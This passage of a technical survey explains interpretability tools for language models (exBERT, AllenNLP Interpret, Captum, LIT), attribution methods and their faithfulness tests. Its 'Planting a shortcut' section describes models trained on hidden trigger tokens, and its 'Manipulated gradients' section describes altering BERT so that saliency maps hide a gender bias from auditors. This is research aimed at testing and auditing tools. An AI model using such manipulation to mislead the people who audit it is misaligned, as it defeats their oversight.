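exBERT's GPT-2 example concerns gender bias. In "The man visited the nurse and told him to attend to his patients", "him" refers to the nurse. Hoover and colleagues looked at GPT-2's prediction after "told", before the model has seen the pronoun. It gave "her" a probability of 90% and "him" 6%. With "doctor" in place of "nurse", "him" rose to 68% and "her" fell to 18%.

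The attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences. Someone comparing only those patterns would have found no sign of the bias, which was obvious from the predictions.

Attention heads still play a part. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), which analyzes GPT-2 small, explains that gender information from an earlier word can reach the last position only through attention heads. "Told" carries no gender information, so some head must have moved the association from "nurse" to a later position. If a head gives "nurse" and "doctor" the same weight, the lines are identical even though the head moves different value vectors.

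The relevant heads may also be in earlier layers, since Vig and colleagues measured the strongest effects in GPT-2 small in layers 4 and 5. They found that most of the gender effect in their pronoun sentences passed through the attention weights in every GPT-2 except a very small compressed version. Attention weights can therefore carry bias, and a user can't rule it out just by seeing that a few drawings look alike.

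### An interpretability illusion

exBERT's search relies on people inferring what a vector represents from the examples it retrieves. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested a related practice, which is to find the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common.

They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the final hidden state of the marker at its start, and called each of the 768 coordinates a neuron. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering data began with dates and described historical events. Those from the novels described characters taking objects out of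 pockets and briefcases. Each set suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are unrelated.

To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions in the same space, along with 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing its type. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's sentences is poor evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the concept they share.

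Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. Within a region, sentences about similar things lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent it. The illusion also depended on the annotator, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction on average and another finding 1.6. Some directions did have a consistent meaning, since certain words became steadily more or less frequent along them in all four datasets.

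exBERT asks a different question. It starts from one token's whole vector and looks for its neighbours, so the clustering that misled the annotators is exactly what makes its matches informative. Its histograms count labels that software assigned in advance, which leaves less room for a user's imagination. Bolukbasi and colleagues also studied whole sentences, and left vectors for individual tokens to future work.

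The dependence on the dataset does carry over to exBERT. It returns 50 matches however distant they are, and a children's novel may contain nothing close to a word from a contract or a medical record. A simple check is to repeat the search in a very different corpus. It also helps to compare the histogram with the proportions in the whole corpus, because 15 nouns among 50 matches mean little if 30% of the corpus's words are nouns. The illusion is most relevant when someone concludes from "these matches are verbs" that "this head detects verbs", since that is a claim about all text based on the neighbours of one token.

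Researchers still infer meanings from examples, now mostly for features, which are directions found by a trained dictionary. A dictionary can have 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), so language models usually write the descriptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses part of the problem with top examples. It gives the model that writes each description up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. A second model then tests the description on separate articles, including passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

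*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether a feature responds to newly generated text that resembles its examples. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero even though their descriptions scored above 0.9. For three of the eight, the way the generated passages began may explain the result.

### When one coordinate dominates the similarity

Cosine similarity also has a weakness, because one large coordinate can dominate it. For the query (3, 1, 20), the stored vector (3, 1, 5) matches the first two coordinates exactly and has a similarity of 0.92. The vector (−3, −1, 20) has the opposite values in those coordinates, but its similarity is 0.95, so the search ranks it higher.

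Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that this happens in real models. They measured the similarity of random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia before and after removing the most influential coordinates. In layer 11 of BERT, after one of the 768 coordinates was removed, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variation in the originals. In the last layer of GPT-2, after three were removed, they explained 23%. The initial embeddings of both models were almost unaffected.

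The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in GPT-2 hardly changed its predictions, so a similarity score can depend mostly on coordinates that barely affect the output. exBERT's matches in the upper layers could therefore partly reflect punctuation or position. Timkey and van Schijndel didn't test nearest-neighbour searches, where the effect may be smaller. They recommended subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation before comparing vectors, which brought the similarities closer to human judgments in almost every layer. Hoover and colleagues don't describe this correction in exBERT.

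### Limits and present status

Hoover and colleagues acknowledged that a few neighbours of a single token don't necessarily show how a head or a vector behaves in general. They intended exBERT for quickly forming and refining hypotheses, with statistical tests to follow. For example, the chemistry program RXNMapper uses one head's attention to match the atoms in a reaction's product to those in its ingredients, and *RXNMapper-v2* chose that head by testing the accuracy of different candidates on a validation set.

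exBERT is still available, but it has changed little. Hoover and colleagues' hosted copy on Hugging Face was still running almost two years after the last change to its files. The code is at version 0.9 and supports only English. According to Hoover and colleagues' installation guide, the attention display works immediately, whereas searching with a new model means processing a corpus and storing what can be many gigabytes of vectors. To search by head, the user may also have to modify the model's own code.

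## AllenNLP Interpret and Captum: scoring input words by gradients

BertViz and exBERT display what a model computes on the way to a prediction but don't measure how much each input word affects it. Saliency maps, also called attributions, score each word by this effect. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Irvine released AllenNLP Interpret in 2019, and researchers at Facebook described Captum in 2020. Both toolkits calculate these scores, mostly from gradients.

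### Four gradient methods

Each token enters the model as an embedding, so the gradient for a token is also a list of numbers, one for each coordinate. Every method has to reduce this list to a single score. The plain or "vanilla" gradient method often takes its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares:

$$s_i=\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x)\rVert_2$$

Here *x_i* is the embedding of token *i*, and *f(x)* is the output to explain, such as a classifier's score for "positive review". A large *s_i* means a small change to this embedding would change the output a lot. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token counts for or against the prediction.

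Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products:

$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$$

This score can be positive or negative. In a linear model, it equals what each input adds to the output, but a neural network is close to linear only for small changes in its input.

Gradients can also differ a lot between nearly identical inputs. The method in *SmoothGrad* (2017), originally for images, adds random noise to the input *n* times and averages the gradients:

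$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_{x_i} f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that averaging cancels much of the noise, though the result is slightly less specific to the exact input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline *x′*, an input that represents the absence of information, and the method averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. For a single coordinate *j*:

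$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

A token's score is usually the sum over its coordinates.

Their example of why this helps is the function *f(x)* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The output is 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 2, so the input has made a difference. But the gradient and gradient × input are both 0 at *x* = 2. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 also gives practically 0, because the noisy copies almost never fall below 1. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½ and integrated gradients give 2 × ½ = 1. A classifier that is already almost certain of its answer can be on a similar flat stretch.

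Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j=f(x)-f(x')$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps, and completeness can be used to check whether there are enough steps. In the example, five evenly spaced steps give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96, while the correct total is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

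### The baseline problem

Completeness determines what the scores add up to, but that total depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example were 1 instead of 0, the same input would get a score of 0, because the function doesn't change between 1 and 2.

Text has no baseline as obvious as the black image, which is also a valid input for an image model. Sundararajan and colleagues set all the embeddings to zero, although no real token has a zero embedding. They argued that this works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. Other options are the average embedding or the embedding of the mask, padding or unknown-word token.

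Even with a fixed baseline, there can be more than one reasonable way to divide the total. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics and averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

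### How AllenNLP Interpret gets its gradients

Most existing code for these methods was for images or for a single model or task. With *AllenNLP Interpret*, Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) wanted the same methods to work on every model in AllenNLP, the Allen Institute's NLP library. Those models have very different outputs. For example, a sentiment classifier gives a whole text one label, while a named entity recognition model tags individual words as people, places or organizations.

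The toolkit relies on every AllenNLP model being able to compute a loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, when it receives a label. It first runs the model, then treats the model's prediction as the correct label, so it explains the answer the model gave even if that answer was wrong. The function `predictions_to_labeled_instances()` turns predictions into labelled examples, and it is the only part that someone has to write for each task. For classification, it takes three lines. For named entity recognition, it returns a separate labelled example for each tag, so the user can examine one tag at a time.

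The software then computes gradients backwards from the loss. A hook, code that runs at a chosen point in the computation, records the gradient at the embedding layer. Every AllenNLP model has such a layer, so the same hook works for all of them. With these two parts in place, adding SmoothGrad to the plain gradient method takes about ten more lines of code.

The best-known example resembles Vig's sentence about the doctor and the nurse. Given "The [blank] rushed to the emergency room to see her patient", BERT fills the blank with "nurse" (47.1%), "woman" (16.4%) or "doctor" (10.0%). The saliency map highlights "her" and "emergency", and Wallace and colleagues concluded that BERT uses both words to predict "nurse". That is plausible, but the map shows the L2 norm, so it doesn't show whether "her" raised or lowered the probability. Changing "her" to "his" and comparing the predictions would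 show which. The toolkit also applies the norm to integrated gradients, so the displayed scores no longer add up to the change in output.

### HotFlip and input reduction

AllenNLP Interpret also uses gradients to edit the text. One of its two editing methods, from *HotFlip* (2017), was originally a way to fool classifiers that read text character by character. Wallace and colleagues use it to replace whole words. If *e* is the current word's embedding and *e′* is a candidate's, the loss should change by about

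$$(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_{e}L$$

The toolkit picks the replacements that should raise the loss the most and repeats this until the prediction changes. The formula only estimates the effect of a replacement, because gradients describe small changes and replacing a word is a large one, so the toolkit runs the model on the edited text to check the prediction. For example, a sentiment model classifies "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!" as positive, but replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" makes the prediction negative. The new sentence is ungrammatical, but it shows that one negative word can outweigh "interesting" and "recommend" in this model.

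The other method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the smallest score as long as the prediction stays the same. In one sentence, the named entity model still tags a person when the only context left is "named", an organization when it is "at", and a location when it is "in downtown". These fragments look like rules the model has learned.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues had developed input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) and found that the words left after reduction often make no sense. They gave one model a passage about Nikola Tesla, and it correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they reduced the question to "did" and left the passage unchanged, the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

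Across three tasks, reduced inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. On the reading task, people's score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the reduced questions. When they compared a reduced question with one shortened at random, they preferred the reduced one only 54% of the time.

The scores can be accurate even when the results look strange. In another example, a passage names the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. "Broncos" had the lowest score, and removing it didn't change the answer. The low score correctly reflected that the model was ignoring a word any human reader would need. Feng and colleagues blamed the strange results on overconfidence, since models aren't trained to give low confidence on meaningless input. When they trained the models to be less certain on reduced questions, the average reduced question in the reading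 task grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

They also found that the scores can change sharply when one word is removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and became the least important after they removed a single unimportant word. Each word's score can therefore depend heavily on which other words are present, even though a saliency map looks like a list of separate contributions.

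### Captum

*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) extended these methods to any model written in PyTorch, the programming library that AllenNLP is also built on. It works with models that take text, images, audio, tables or a combination of these. Its gradient methods and its methods that alter or remove parts of the input share an interface, so a user can easily switch between them.

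Captum can also compute attributions for neurons inside a model. Layer attribution scores how much each neuron in a hidden layer contributed to the output. Neuron attribution scores how much each input contributed to one neuron's activation. A user could therefore look for the neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then for the words that contributed most to those neurons' activations, whereas the methods in AllenNLP Interpret relate the output directly to the input words.

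The library also comes with two measures for evaluating scores. Infidelity tests whether the scores Φ correctly predict what happens to the output *F* when the input changes by a random amount *I*:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi(F,x)-(F(x)-F(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

A perfect result is 0. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the scores can change when the input changes slightly. Feng and colleagues observed this kind of instability.

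Infidelity depends on the choice of *I*. In the flat function above, the gradient at 2 is 0, and small changes to the input don't affect the output. The gradient therefore has an infidelity of 0 for small changes, although it gives no credit to an input that raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives that input a score of 1, which has an infidelity of 0 if the change is a return to the baseline. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report an infidelity of 0.00 for all six of their example film reviews, but they used very small random changes, so this is little evidence of what would happen if a word were missing.

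### Removing the highest-scoring words

The methods can give opposite results on real text. In one film review scored for a BERT classifier, "eastwood" ranked highest of all the words by the gradient's L2 norm, lowest by gradient × input, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A user couldn't tell from these scores whether the model relies on actors' names.

A common test is to mask the highest-scoring words and see how quickly the model's performance drops. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, did this with three types of network and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying film reviews, and classifying tweets. They masked from 10% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with the words each method scored highest. They computed the area under the performance curve,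 which is smaller if the method found the words the model needed. Each result is an average over five models. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
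| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

LIME hides many random subsets of the words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Occlusion hides one word at a time.

The L2 norm did much better than the mean. Averaging the products ranks words in the same order as summing them, so the fourth row is the standard version of gradient × input. On the shorter texts, that version did about as well as random scores. On the film reviews, which averaged 835 words or word pieces, no method clearly beat random scores. Atanasova and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients.

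Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out for images that performance on this kind of test may drop because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because it lacks important information. They could find no experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural input, so they relied on mathematical axioms.

### Planting a shortcut

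Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided much of this problem by making models whose most important words they already knew. They took datasets of film reviews and toxic comments and added examples in which artificial tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In the second, a token like this counted only if another token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

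They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts containing these tokens, the trained models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. A faithful method should therefore give the planted tokens the highest scores. The researchers measured precision, the share of planted tokens among the one or two highest-scoring tokens, depending on the rule. They ran nine tests for each model, one for each combination of three datasets and three rules, and the table shows the worst and best results.

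| Method | BERT | LSTM (a recurrent network) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |
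| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

For BERT, the simplest method was the best by a wide margin. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored the same as gradient × input on all nine tests, so averaging over 100 or even 1,000 steps did not help. Integrated gradients generally did better with a mask baseline but still missed many of the planted tokens. The rankings were quite different for the recurrent network, so a method that works on one architecture may not work on another.

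Both studies therefore support AllenNLP Interpret's choice of the L2 norm for BERT. The evidence is strongest for the question Bastings and colleagues tested, whether a classifier relies on a few specific tokens, though they trained only one model for each condition, all in English. The score also doesn't reveal the rule itself. If two tokens matter only in a certain order, a saliency map can highlight both but can't show that the order matters.

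### Manipulated gradients

Integrated gradients did much better in a test of deliberate deception. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) considers a company that wants to hide how its model works from an outside auditor. The researchers, who included four of the six people who wrote AllenNLP Interpret, altered BERT models so that the predictions stayed almost the same while the gradients pointed to irrelevant words.

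In a sentiment model, the manipulation raised the share of sentences in which the first word had the highest gradient score from 8.3% to 99.5%, while 99% of predictions stayed the same. With SmoothGrad, the share rose from 7.9% to 98.3%, but with integrated gradients it rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. A stronger version of the manipulation raised the share for integrated gradients to 47.8%.

They also trained a model to distinguish surgeons' biographies from those of other physicians, using data chosen to make it rely on gender. At first, the gradient method gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more credit than the average word. After the manipulation it gave them 56% less, so an auditor using this method could easily have missed the bias. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns far more credit than the average word.

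A function can be steep at one point without rising or falling much overall. Integrated gradients average over a whole path, so many of these steep stretches cancel out. This is a more likely reason for the difference than the one Wang and colleagues gave, which was implementation invariance, the property that two models with identical outputs on every input get identical scores. Plain gradients have this property too, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out.

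A saliency map therefore isn't enough to rule out problems in a model whose developer has a reason to hide them, though the results don't suggest that ordinary training produces misleading gradients like these. Wang and colleagues recommended using several methods that are as different as possible, including ones like LIME that don't need gradients.

### Replies and newer tests

The case for integrated gradients rests largely on the claim that it is the only method that satisfies certain reasonable axioms, but later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results strengthen the theory but don't help users choose a baseline,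 and that choice made a large difference in the tests on BERT.

Recent work has focused more on what a test of faithfulness should measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several definitions of faithfulness that aren't equivalent. One is completeness, which integrated gradients satisfy automatically, so passing that test gives no new information about them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that two existing measures, which partially hide each word according to its score, compare methods unfairly because a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. The proposed correction makes every method keep the same expected amount.

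*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that both main families of methods fail. Gradients describe tiny changes, so they don't predict the effect of removing a word. Methods that remove words measure larger changes, but on inputs the model never saw in training. The paper proposes training models on masked text from the start, so that masking a word later is a fair test. Someone studying an existing model can't do this.

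Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied attribution to features from a trained dictionary instead of words. They compared the scores from integrated gradients, gradient × input and SHAP with the effects of removing or amplifying features. SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features. In pairs of texts that differed by a known change in sentiment, attribution scored 0.79 at locating an inserted signal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.52 when the change was a deletion. A low attribution score for a feature is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

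### From classification to generated text

AllenNLP Interpret depended on AllenNLP, which the Allen Institute stopped developing in 2022. The project page by Wallace and colleagues still lists the toolkit's live demos, tutorials and code. Development of Captum continued, and other libraries use it for their calculations. These include Inseq, which specializes in text generation, and Ecco, which a later section covers.

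A model generates text by predicting one token at a time, so the scores form a grid with the input along one side and the output along the other. Miglani, Yang and colleagues added support for generated text to Captum and described it in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023). They focused mostly on methods that change the input, while Inseq and Ecco mainly use gradients to score individual tokens.

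The paper's main example is a prompt that introduces Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and leaves the model to list his personal interests. Removing the token "Palm" would leave a town that doesn't exist, and the model's response might be misleading. Captum therefore lets the user replace "Palm Coast" as a unit with another real city, such as Seattle. The user can also supply a list of replacements, or change related details together, such as the name and the pronoun. These replacements provide a meaningful baseline, but the user has to choose them for every prompt.

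Miglani and colleagues scored how each detail in the prompt affected the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". "Palm Coast" contributed most to golf (1.08), followed by "lawyer" (0.76). "Dave" made golf more likely (0.47) and cooking less likely (−0.45), which suggests a gender stereotype. In another test, they gave a model four labelled film reviews as examples before asking it to classify a clearly positive one. All four examples made the model less confident in the correct answer, and a positive review lowered its confidence the most.

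Scoring each generated token separately misses influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for this influence by connecting the scores of the generated tokens in a graph. The graph method beat separate scoring in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, on two datasets with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The tests altered the input and measured the effect, so they have the same weakness as the word-removal tests above.

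*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) combines ten attribution methods for classification and generation in one library for Hugging Face models, with two measures of faithfulness. Its co-author Gabriele Sarti also created Inseq. By default, Interpreto scores whole words and multiplies gradients by the input. In the BERT results, gradient × input did well when the coordinates were combined with the L2 norm but poorly with the mean, so users may want to check how Interpreto combines them.

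Interpreto has a second module that searches for concepts in a model's activations. To show why it is needed, Poché and colleagues describe a user debugging an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, but several predictions are wrong. The concepts show that the model doesn't separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and the user eventually discovers that two data sources numbered the emotions differently.

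## The Language Interpretability Tool: one interface for data, explanations and edited inputs

A saliency map explains one prediction at a time. Someone who sees a suspicious word highlighted will also want to know whether the model makes the same mistake on other texts, and whether changing the word changes the answer. In 2020, finding out usually meant switching between several programs, and adapting a method to a new model could take days. Researchers at Google built the Language Interpretability Tool, or LIT, to do all of this in one browser window. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) list three questions LIT should help answer: why a model made a particular prediction, when the model performs poorly, and what happens when the input is changed in a controlled way.

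Two tools from 2019 had already addressed the last two questions, the What-If Tool mainly for tabular data and Errudite for text.

### Editing a row of data in the What-If Tool

The What-If Tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The user changes a value in one example and runs the model again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Changing one person's capital gain from $3,411 to $20,000 raised the network's score for the higher income from 0.336 to 0.991.

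The tool can also find the most similar person with the opposite prediction. It measures similarity by adding up the differences across all columns, dividing each numeric difference by that column's standard deviation so that columns with large numbers don't dominate. In the census example, the closest person with a high predicted income had a capital gain of $0. This seems to contradict the edit, but a plot of the score against capital gain explained it. The network associated small gains with low incomes and large gains with high ones, while a gain of zero didn't clearly point either way, a pattern that the single edit couldn't show.

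Wexler and colleagues also described what people found in their own work. A researcher at a large technology company noticed that changing one feature never affected the predictions, and discovered a bug that kept it from reaching the model. Students at MIT trained a classifier to imitate the Boston police's decisions about whom to search or frisk. For many stops, the nearest example with the opposite prediction was identical except for the officer's ID and the date and time. The students hadn't planned to look closely at the officers. This result describes the classifier, so the students would have to check it against the police records before drawing conclusions about the department.

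### Testing explanations of errors with Errudite

Unlike a table with a column for capital gain, a sentence has no fixed columns to vary, so Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues designed a query language in *Errudite* (2019) that selects texts by linguistic properties, such as questions longer than 20 tokens or answers that are people's names. They wanted to improve on the usual practice of reading a small sample of errors and guessing at the causes. The samples in ten papers they surveyed ranged from 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total.

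Their main example is a model that answers questions by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Several researchers believed that distractors confused it, so that when a question asked for a person, the model would pick the wrong person. Wu and colleagues found 192 errors in which the model's answer was wrong but of the right type, 5.7% of all its errors. They then included the questions it had answered correctly:

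| Questions included | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is a named entity | 80% |
| The passage also contains other entities of that type | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of that type | 88% |

Other entities of the same type barely affected accuracy, so distractors don't usually confuse this model, but they could still have caused the 192 errors. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in each passage with "#" and ran the model again. The model gave the correct answer in 91 cases and a different wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it selected the same place in the text, which now contained "#".

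The 56 new wrong answers were almost always other distractors, so Wu and colleagues concluded that distractors seem to confuse the model when it gets such questions wrong. The test isn't conclusive, because deleting the model's first choice pushes it towards another answer whatever caused the original mistake. A few of the ten participants in Errudite's user study also worried that such edits might have unintended side effects.

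The same study showed how vague an error description can be. The participants, who all had experience with this type of model, tried to recreate an error category called "imprecise answer boundaries" from an earlier paper. They were very confident that they had matched its definition, but their versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. A written query lets other researchers see which definition was used, though it doesn't settle which one is right.

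Later work automated more of the editing. Jeffrey Heer, who co-wrote *Errudite*, also co-wrote a paper on Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to produce varied and realistic edits of a sentence. Creating training and test examples with Polyjuice took about 70% less annotation effort than writing them by hand.

### How LIT's panels work together

Three of the What-If Tool's six authors helped build LIT, as did Sebastian Gehrmann, who had worked on LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis and exBERT. LIT's first version had ten kinds of panel, including attention drawings and saliency maps like those in the earlier tools.

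The panels share a selection, so selecting examples in one updates the others. To find where a sentiment classifier does badly, a user can start with the confusion matrix, which counts the examples for each combination of correct and predicted label. Clicking on a cell selects its examples, such as all the negative reviews that the model classed as positive. The data table then lists these reviews, and the metrics table shows scores for this group alone. The user can save the group as a named "slice", or open one review to see its saliency map.

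The user can then edit the review and immediately see the new prediction. LIT can also generate edits automatically by substituting words, translating the text into another language and back, or running HotFlip. Some edits change the correct label (replacing "great" with "terrible" throughout a dataset makes many positive reviews negative), so LIT lets the user correct the labels before adding the new examples. A side-by-side mode compares two versions of a text in the same model, or two models on the same text.

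### The spec system

LIT needs a way to determine which panels make sense for a given model. Tenney and colleagues solved this with "specs", lists that declare each model's and dataset's fields and their types. Their example is textual entailment, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows some of the fields.

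| Declared by | Field | Type | What LIT does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | `premise`, `hypothesis` | Text | Shows editable text and passes it to the model |
| Dataset | `label` | One of three classes | Uses it as the correct answer |
| Dataset | `genre` | Category | Calculates accuracy for each genre |
| Model | `probas` | Class probabilities, with `label` as parent | Shows predictions and calculates metrics |
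| Model | `output_embs` | Embeddings | Plots the examples as points in space |
| Model | `premise_grad` | Gradients, aligned with the premise's tokens | Draws a saliency map |
| Model | `attention_layer0` | Attention weights | Draws attention patterns |

The metrics component, for example, searches the model's spec for any field that contains class probabilities. If the values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the field's vocabulary lists the classes in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction, the prediction is entailment. The component compares this with `label`, the field given in the parent setting, and counts an error if the label is "neutral". The code doesn't refer to entailment, so it also works for sentiment or any other classification task.

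The same matching determines which panels appear, so the embedding plot opens only if the model declares embeddings. The `genre` field is useful even though the model never receives it, because a user can check whether accuracy is lower on, for example, telephone conversations than on fiction.

To add a model, a developer writes its specs and a `predict()` function that returns the declared values as ordinary arrays. The specs have to be correct, because LIT can't detect from the types alone that the classes are listed in the wrong order.

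### What it costs to support any framework

LIT can work with TensorFlow, PyTorch or a model on a remote server because, unlike AllenNLP Interpret, it doesn't rely on its models sharing a known structure. However, it receives only the values that `predict()` returns.

This is enough for LIME, which needs only predictions for altered texts. Plain gradients take somewhat more work because the developer has to calculate and return them as another field. Integrated gradients are harder still because the developer also has to write code that feeds embeddings between the baseline and the real text directly into the model. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that methods like this need more code in LIT than in AllenNLP Interpret or Captum.

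The first version could also handle only about 10,000 examples at once, while the What-If Tool could load about 100,000 rows of a table on an ordinary laptop. Tenney and colleagues recommended other software for larger datasets, but the alternative they named gives only overall statistics, not explanations of single predictions.

### Does the model understand "not"?

In their first case study, Tenney and colleagues tested how a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. They searched a standard set of film reviews for "not" and found 56 examples, and the model had classified all of them correctly. This is encouraging, but a model that gets 5% of such sentences wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 56 right. The search also left out other forms of negation, such as "never" and "hardly".

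They then looked at one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The saliency map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, which confirms that the word matters here. But a model that handles negation and one that treats "not" as just another negative word could both produce this result.

Their second, more informative edit changed "ultimate" to "worst", which gives "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie." A model that only added up positive and negative words should rate this as very negative, but BERT gave it a mildly positive score. It had apparently combined "not" and "worst", at least in this sentence. Applying similar edits to all 56 examples would show how general this is.

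### Pronouns and occupations

The second case study used Winogender, a dataset for measuring gender bias in coreference. Each sentence mentions someone by occupation, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer, with a pronoun that refers to one of them. The dataset repeats each sentence with different pronouns.

Tenney and colleagues used LIT's scatter plot to select occupations in which less than 25% of US workers are women. They then split the results by pronoun and by the correct answer. When the pronoun referred to the person with the occupation, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones. Guessing at random between the two people would be right 50% of the time.

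Only the pronoun differs between the matched sentences, so this is good evidence that its gender affects the model's answers. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary text, which is rarely as ambiguous as these templates. It also doesn't show which part of the model is responsible. Vig and colleagues' method of swapping attention weights between runs can help identify that part, but none of LIT's ten panels implements it.

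### Tracing a mistake to the training data

The third case study began with a bad summary of a news story, in which the model T5 wrote that "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". Tenney and colleagues found it by plotting each summary's ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, and choosing one with a middling score. LIT's display of word probabilities showed that T5 had given "by" a probability of 28.7%.

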